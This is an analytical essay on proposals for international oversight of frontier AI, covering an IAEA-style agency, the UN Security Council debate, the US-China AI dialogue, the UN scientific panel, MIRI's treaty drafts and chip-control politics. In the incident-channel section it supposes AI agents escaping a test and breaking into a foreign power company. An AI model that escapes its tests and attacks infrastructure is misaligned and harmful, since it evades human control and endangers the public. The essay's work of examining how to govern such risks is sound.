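Setting up such an agency would take time. President Eisenhower proposed the IAEA in December 1953, and its Statute took effect in July 1957, even though both superpowers had taken part in the negotiations. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objects that a global agreement takes years, while European and American authorities could already use existing laws to threaten AI companies with huge fines and their executives with prison. Using those laws would be faster, but they would not stop a government's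 own secret project. Authorities can also enforce them while diplomats negotiate.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September

France had asked the Council to take up AI and security before that month's General Assembly, according to Reporter.gr. Trump told the Assembly on 22 September that the US would reject any "globalist" scheme to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said at the UN the next day that the speed of progress was no reason to halt development or restrict it through new global structures.

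The heads of the two best-known American AI companies disagreed with their government. Altman argued that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that accountable governments should shape them. He added that rival countries had cooperated over powerful technologies before. Amodei, who had requested a ban on AI-designed biological weapons, also wanted evaluation systems to track AI progress worldwide. Companies have a commercial reason to want common rules, because a safety rule puts a company at less of a disadvantage when its competitors must follow it too. The request may still be sincere, but this motive means that companies will favour rules that suit them.

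The Council could act on the biological weapons request without creating a new institution. In 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which used Chapter VII to require every state to pass laws against private groups acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to prosecute anyone who used AI to design such a weapon, and to make AI companies guard against it. No permanent member would have to give up a weapon it admits to having, so a veto seems less likely than it would over a limit on training. But the committee that oversees Resolution 1540 mainly collects reports and offers help, and does not punish states that fail to pass the laws.

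In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, perhaps based in Shanghai. Chinese officials presented it mainly as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries gain access to AI. A government can want such an organisation and still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its data centres, so China's support for stronger regulation does not necessarily mean it would accept verification at home.

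Russia has questioned whether the Security Council should deal with AI. At the Council's first meeting on the subject, which Britain organised in July 2023, the Russian representative said experts should first discuss the technology in specialised forums, possibly for years. Russia could use the same argument to oppose a resolution that referred AI violations to the Council.

### The American-Chinese channel

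The US and China turned to direct talks. On 25 September, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in a statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The next exchange was due by November.

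An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company, for example, officials in Washington could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the other government may refuse to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when his American counterpart sought a call after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that does receive an explanation may also doubt it, and the channel provides no inspectors to check it.

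The two countries had reached a narrower understanding in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls this encouraging but notes that the leaders did not say how it should work in practice. It argues that leaders must at least know which assessments an AI system produced and have the authority and time to disregard them. Neither government can easily check whether the other meets those conditions.

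Small agreements can still lead to larger ones. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the partial test ban. They had already been discussing a ban for almost five years, so the hotline was probably more a sign of better relations than a cause of the treaty. Regular AI talks could similarly prepare for a two-member council like the one in MIRI's November 2025 draft, though each government could block a finding against itself. Other countries would have no say in such a council, which helps explain why many of them want their own institution.

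### The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The new institution could build on "existing international mechanisms", including two that the General Assembly created in August 2025 on the recommendation of the UN's advisers. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Its yearly report summarises existing research on the opportunities and risks of AI, and must be useful to policymakers without telling them what to do. The Panel can also publish shorter briefs on particular subjects. The first brief appeared on 21 September 2026, the day of the Finnish-Norwegian call, and Guterres urged AI laboratories to work with the Panel, according to Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026).

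The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss the Panel's report and share their experience. The Assembly scheduled the first two meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The co-chairs publish a non-binding summary of the discussion.

Both bodies deal only with non-military AI. The Panel cannot enter a data centre or demand a company's records, so it depends on what researchers and companies choose to publish. It could help an AI agency decide which abilities should count as a threshold, much as climate scientists inform negotiations on emissions, but someone else would have to establish whether a particular model had crossed it.

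The US opposed even this modest arrangement. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the US and Paraguay against. The vote shows that a large majority can set up a UN body on AI over American objections, but not one with the power to compel compliance.

### The argument over the nuclear model

The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is too general a technology for the nuclear comparison to work. People use AI in almost every industry, and anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. The commentary also says it is uncertain whether AI helps unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, and that even if it does, it is only one of several things that make such weapons easier to build. More physicists with doctorates would also help a country build them,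 but governments do not regulate degrees as they regulate weapons.

*Regulating AI Is Easier Than You Think* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), takes the opposite view. It accepts that AI is a general-purpose technology but argues that the nuclear system offers a template. States spread peaceful nuclear energy while controlling the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. A similar system for AI could share the technology's benefits while restricting key inputs.

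Chips make the second argument plausible for large training runs, but they are harder to control by type than nuclear fuel. A state has to enrich most power-station fuel further before using it in a bomb, and inspectors can look for signs that it has. A company can use the chips that it uses to answer customers' questions to train a forbidden model, without changing them physically. Open models are a bigger difficulty, because no agency can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. This is a strong objection to rules on possessing existing models, but a much weaker one to limits on training new ones.

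The comparison with degrees is weaker than it sounds, because governments do restrict knowledge when they consider the danger serious and can keep the rule narrow. In 2016 the Security Council ordered states to stop teaching advanced physics and several other subjects to North Koreans where this could help their country's weapons programmes. The attack on Hugging Face also makes it hard to treat AI's risks to computer security as hypothetical, although it provides little evidence about biological weapons.

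A more serious problem with the nuclear model is that the NPT lets the five recognised nuclear powers decide which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI agency with the same rule could inspect Brazil and South Africa thoroughly while the US and China trained any model they wanted at sites they kept closed.

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence think the NPT is too weak for another reason. In annotations to its proposed September 2025 treaty, MIRI explains that the NPT limits a threat that already exists, whereas MIRI's treaty is meant to prevent one from ever existing. Because a single superintelligence built anywhere could cause disaster, MIRI wants to bar states from helping others build one and also require them to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop it.

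MIRI cites as a precedent the 1995 protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The US and China both joined, and states agreed to the ban before armies had used such weapons widely. But the protocol has no inspectors, and armies had plenty of other ways to disable an enemy. It supports the idea that states can ban a weapon early, though it offers little guidance on enforcing a ban on a technology that could bring enormous power.

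### An agency without a treaty

"An IAEA for AI" leaves out the NPT, which is half of the nuclear system. The IAEA opened in 1957, but the NPT did not take effect until 1970. Before then, the IAEA inspected only what states chose to submit, often because a supplier of nuclear equipment had insisted on it. An AI agency without a treaty limiting AI would begin in the same position, with inspectors but few rules for them to check.

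Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats the agency and the treaty as separate institutions that would support each other. Each country would regulate its own AI companies according to how much computing they used, and an International AI Agency would monitor these national systems. A second agreement would bar states without a certified system from importing advanced chips. The proposal is close to the certification plan of Trager and colleagues, though Belfield also considers a joint project in which the US and its allies would train the most advanced models themselves. Such a project might reassure its members but alarm China.

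Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that AI companies' warnings make legal work on international AI regulation urgent. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, maintain that states can constrain the development and release of frontier AI in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. If they are right, an agency could hold companies to more than a cap on computing. Some body would still need the authority to make findings of non-compliance.

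PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) describes a plan by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that relies on market access. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and EU members would admit AI products only from companies that accepted testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and an incident-monitoring system. LaForge and Orr want them to agree on red lines for frontier AI before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

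| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would check | Who would rule on a violation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish-Norwegian call | Release of untested models | Independent evaluators, with an institution to "enable" verification | Left open | A meeting of states |
| US-China channel | Nothing | Each government | Nobody | Talks |
| LaForge and Orr | Sale of models that fail common standards | Independent auditors | Governments that control the markets | Loss of market access |
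| Belfield | Frontier AI, through national rules | National regulators and an international agency | The agency, through certification | Loss of chip imports |
| MIRI, September 2025 | Large training runs and some research | An international agency | A council, by majority | Sanctions, surrender of hardware or Protective Actions |

Restricting market access is the quickest of these penalties to arrange because neither the US nor China has to agree to it. It would pressure companies that need foreign customers, but the US could retaliate. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he considered unfair to American companies. A country that depends on American chips might then abandon the common standards. The plan would work better if the countries moved together, since punishing all of them would hurt the US more.

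### Could an institution start without the two leading powers?

Reporter.gr notes that many analysts think a global standards body would have little effect without American and Chinese support. The countries that most want one are largely users of AI and do not host the leading companies.

The first signatories have some leverage. The Dutch and German governments could make sales of ASML's best chipmaking machines, which need German mirrors, conditional on inspections. The United Arab Emirates, another signatory, is building one of the world's largest AI data centre sites with American companies. If the Emirates and the companies agreed, an agency could test its methods there and gain experience with real equipment. The US might then more readily accept its inspectors, if they had worked at an American company's site without leaking its secrets.

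The body that monitors nuclear tests is a useful precedent. The test-ban treaty of 1996 has never taken effect, partly because the US and China have signed it but not ratified it. Its signatories nevertheless set up a commission that built a network of about 300 monitoring stations, which detected all six North Korean tests. The commission cannot carry out on-site inspections until the treaty takes effect. An AI institution could likewise develop detection before states agreed on penalties. However, the US and China both helped to build the test-ban network, and monitors cannot detect a training run from abroad as they can an explosion.

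American politics may also change. In the November 2026 elections, the Democrats won 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate and at least 250 of the 435 in the House of Representatives, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to avoid being blocked in the Senate. But Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

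Congress has less influence over a treaty. The Senate can approve one by a two-thirds vote, but only the president can negotiate and ratify it, so the US is unlikely to join an AI institution before January 2029 unless Trump changes his mind. Wiblin sees more hope for laws that both parties already support, such as stronger export controls and measures against chip smuggling. These might also include protection for whistleblowers and mandatory reports of AI incidents. He argues that tighter chip controls would also strengthen the American position in any later negotiation with China. They might, but they would also give China another reason to build its own chips, and an agreement would constrain China less once it no longer needed foreign chips.
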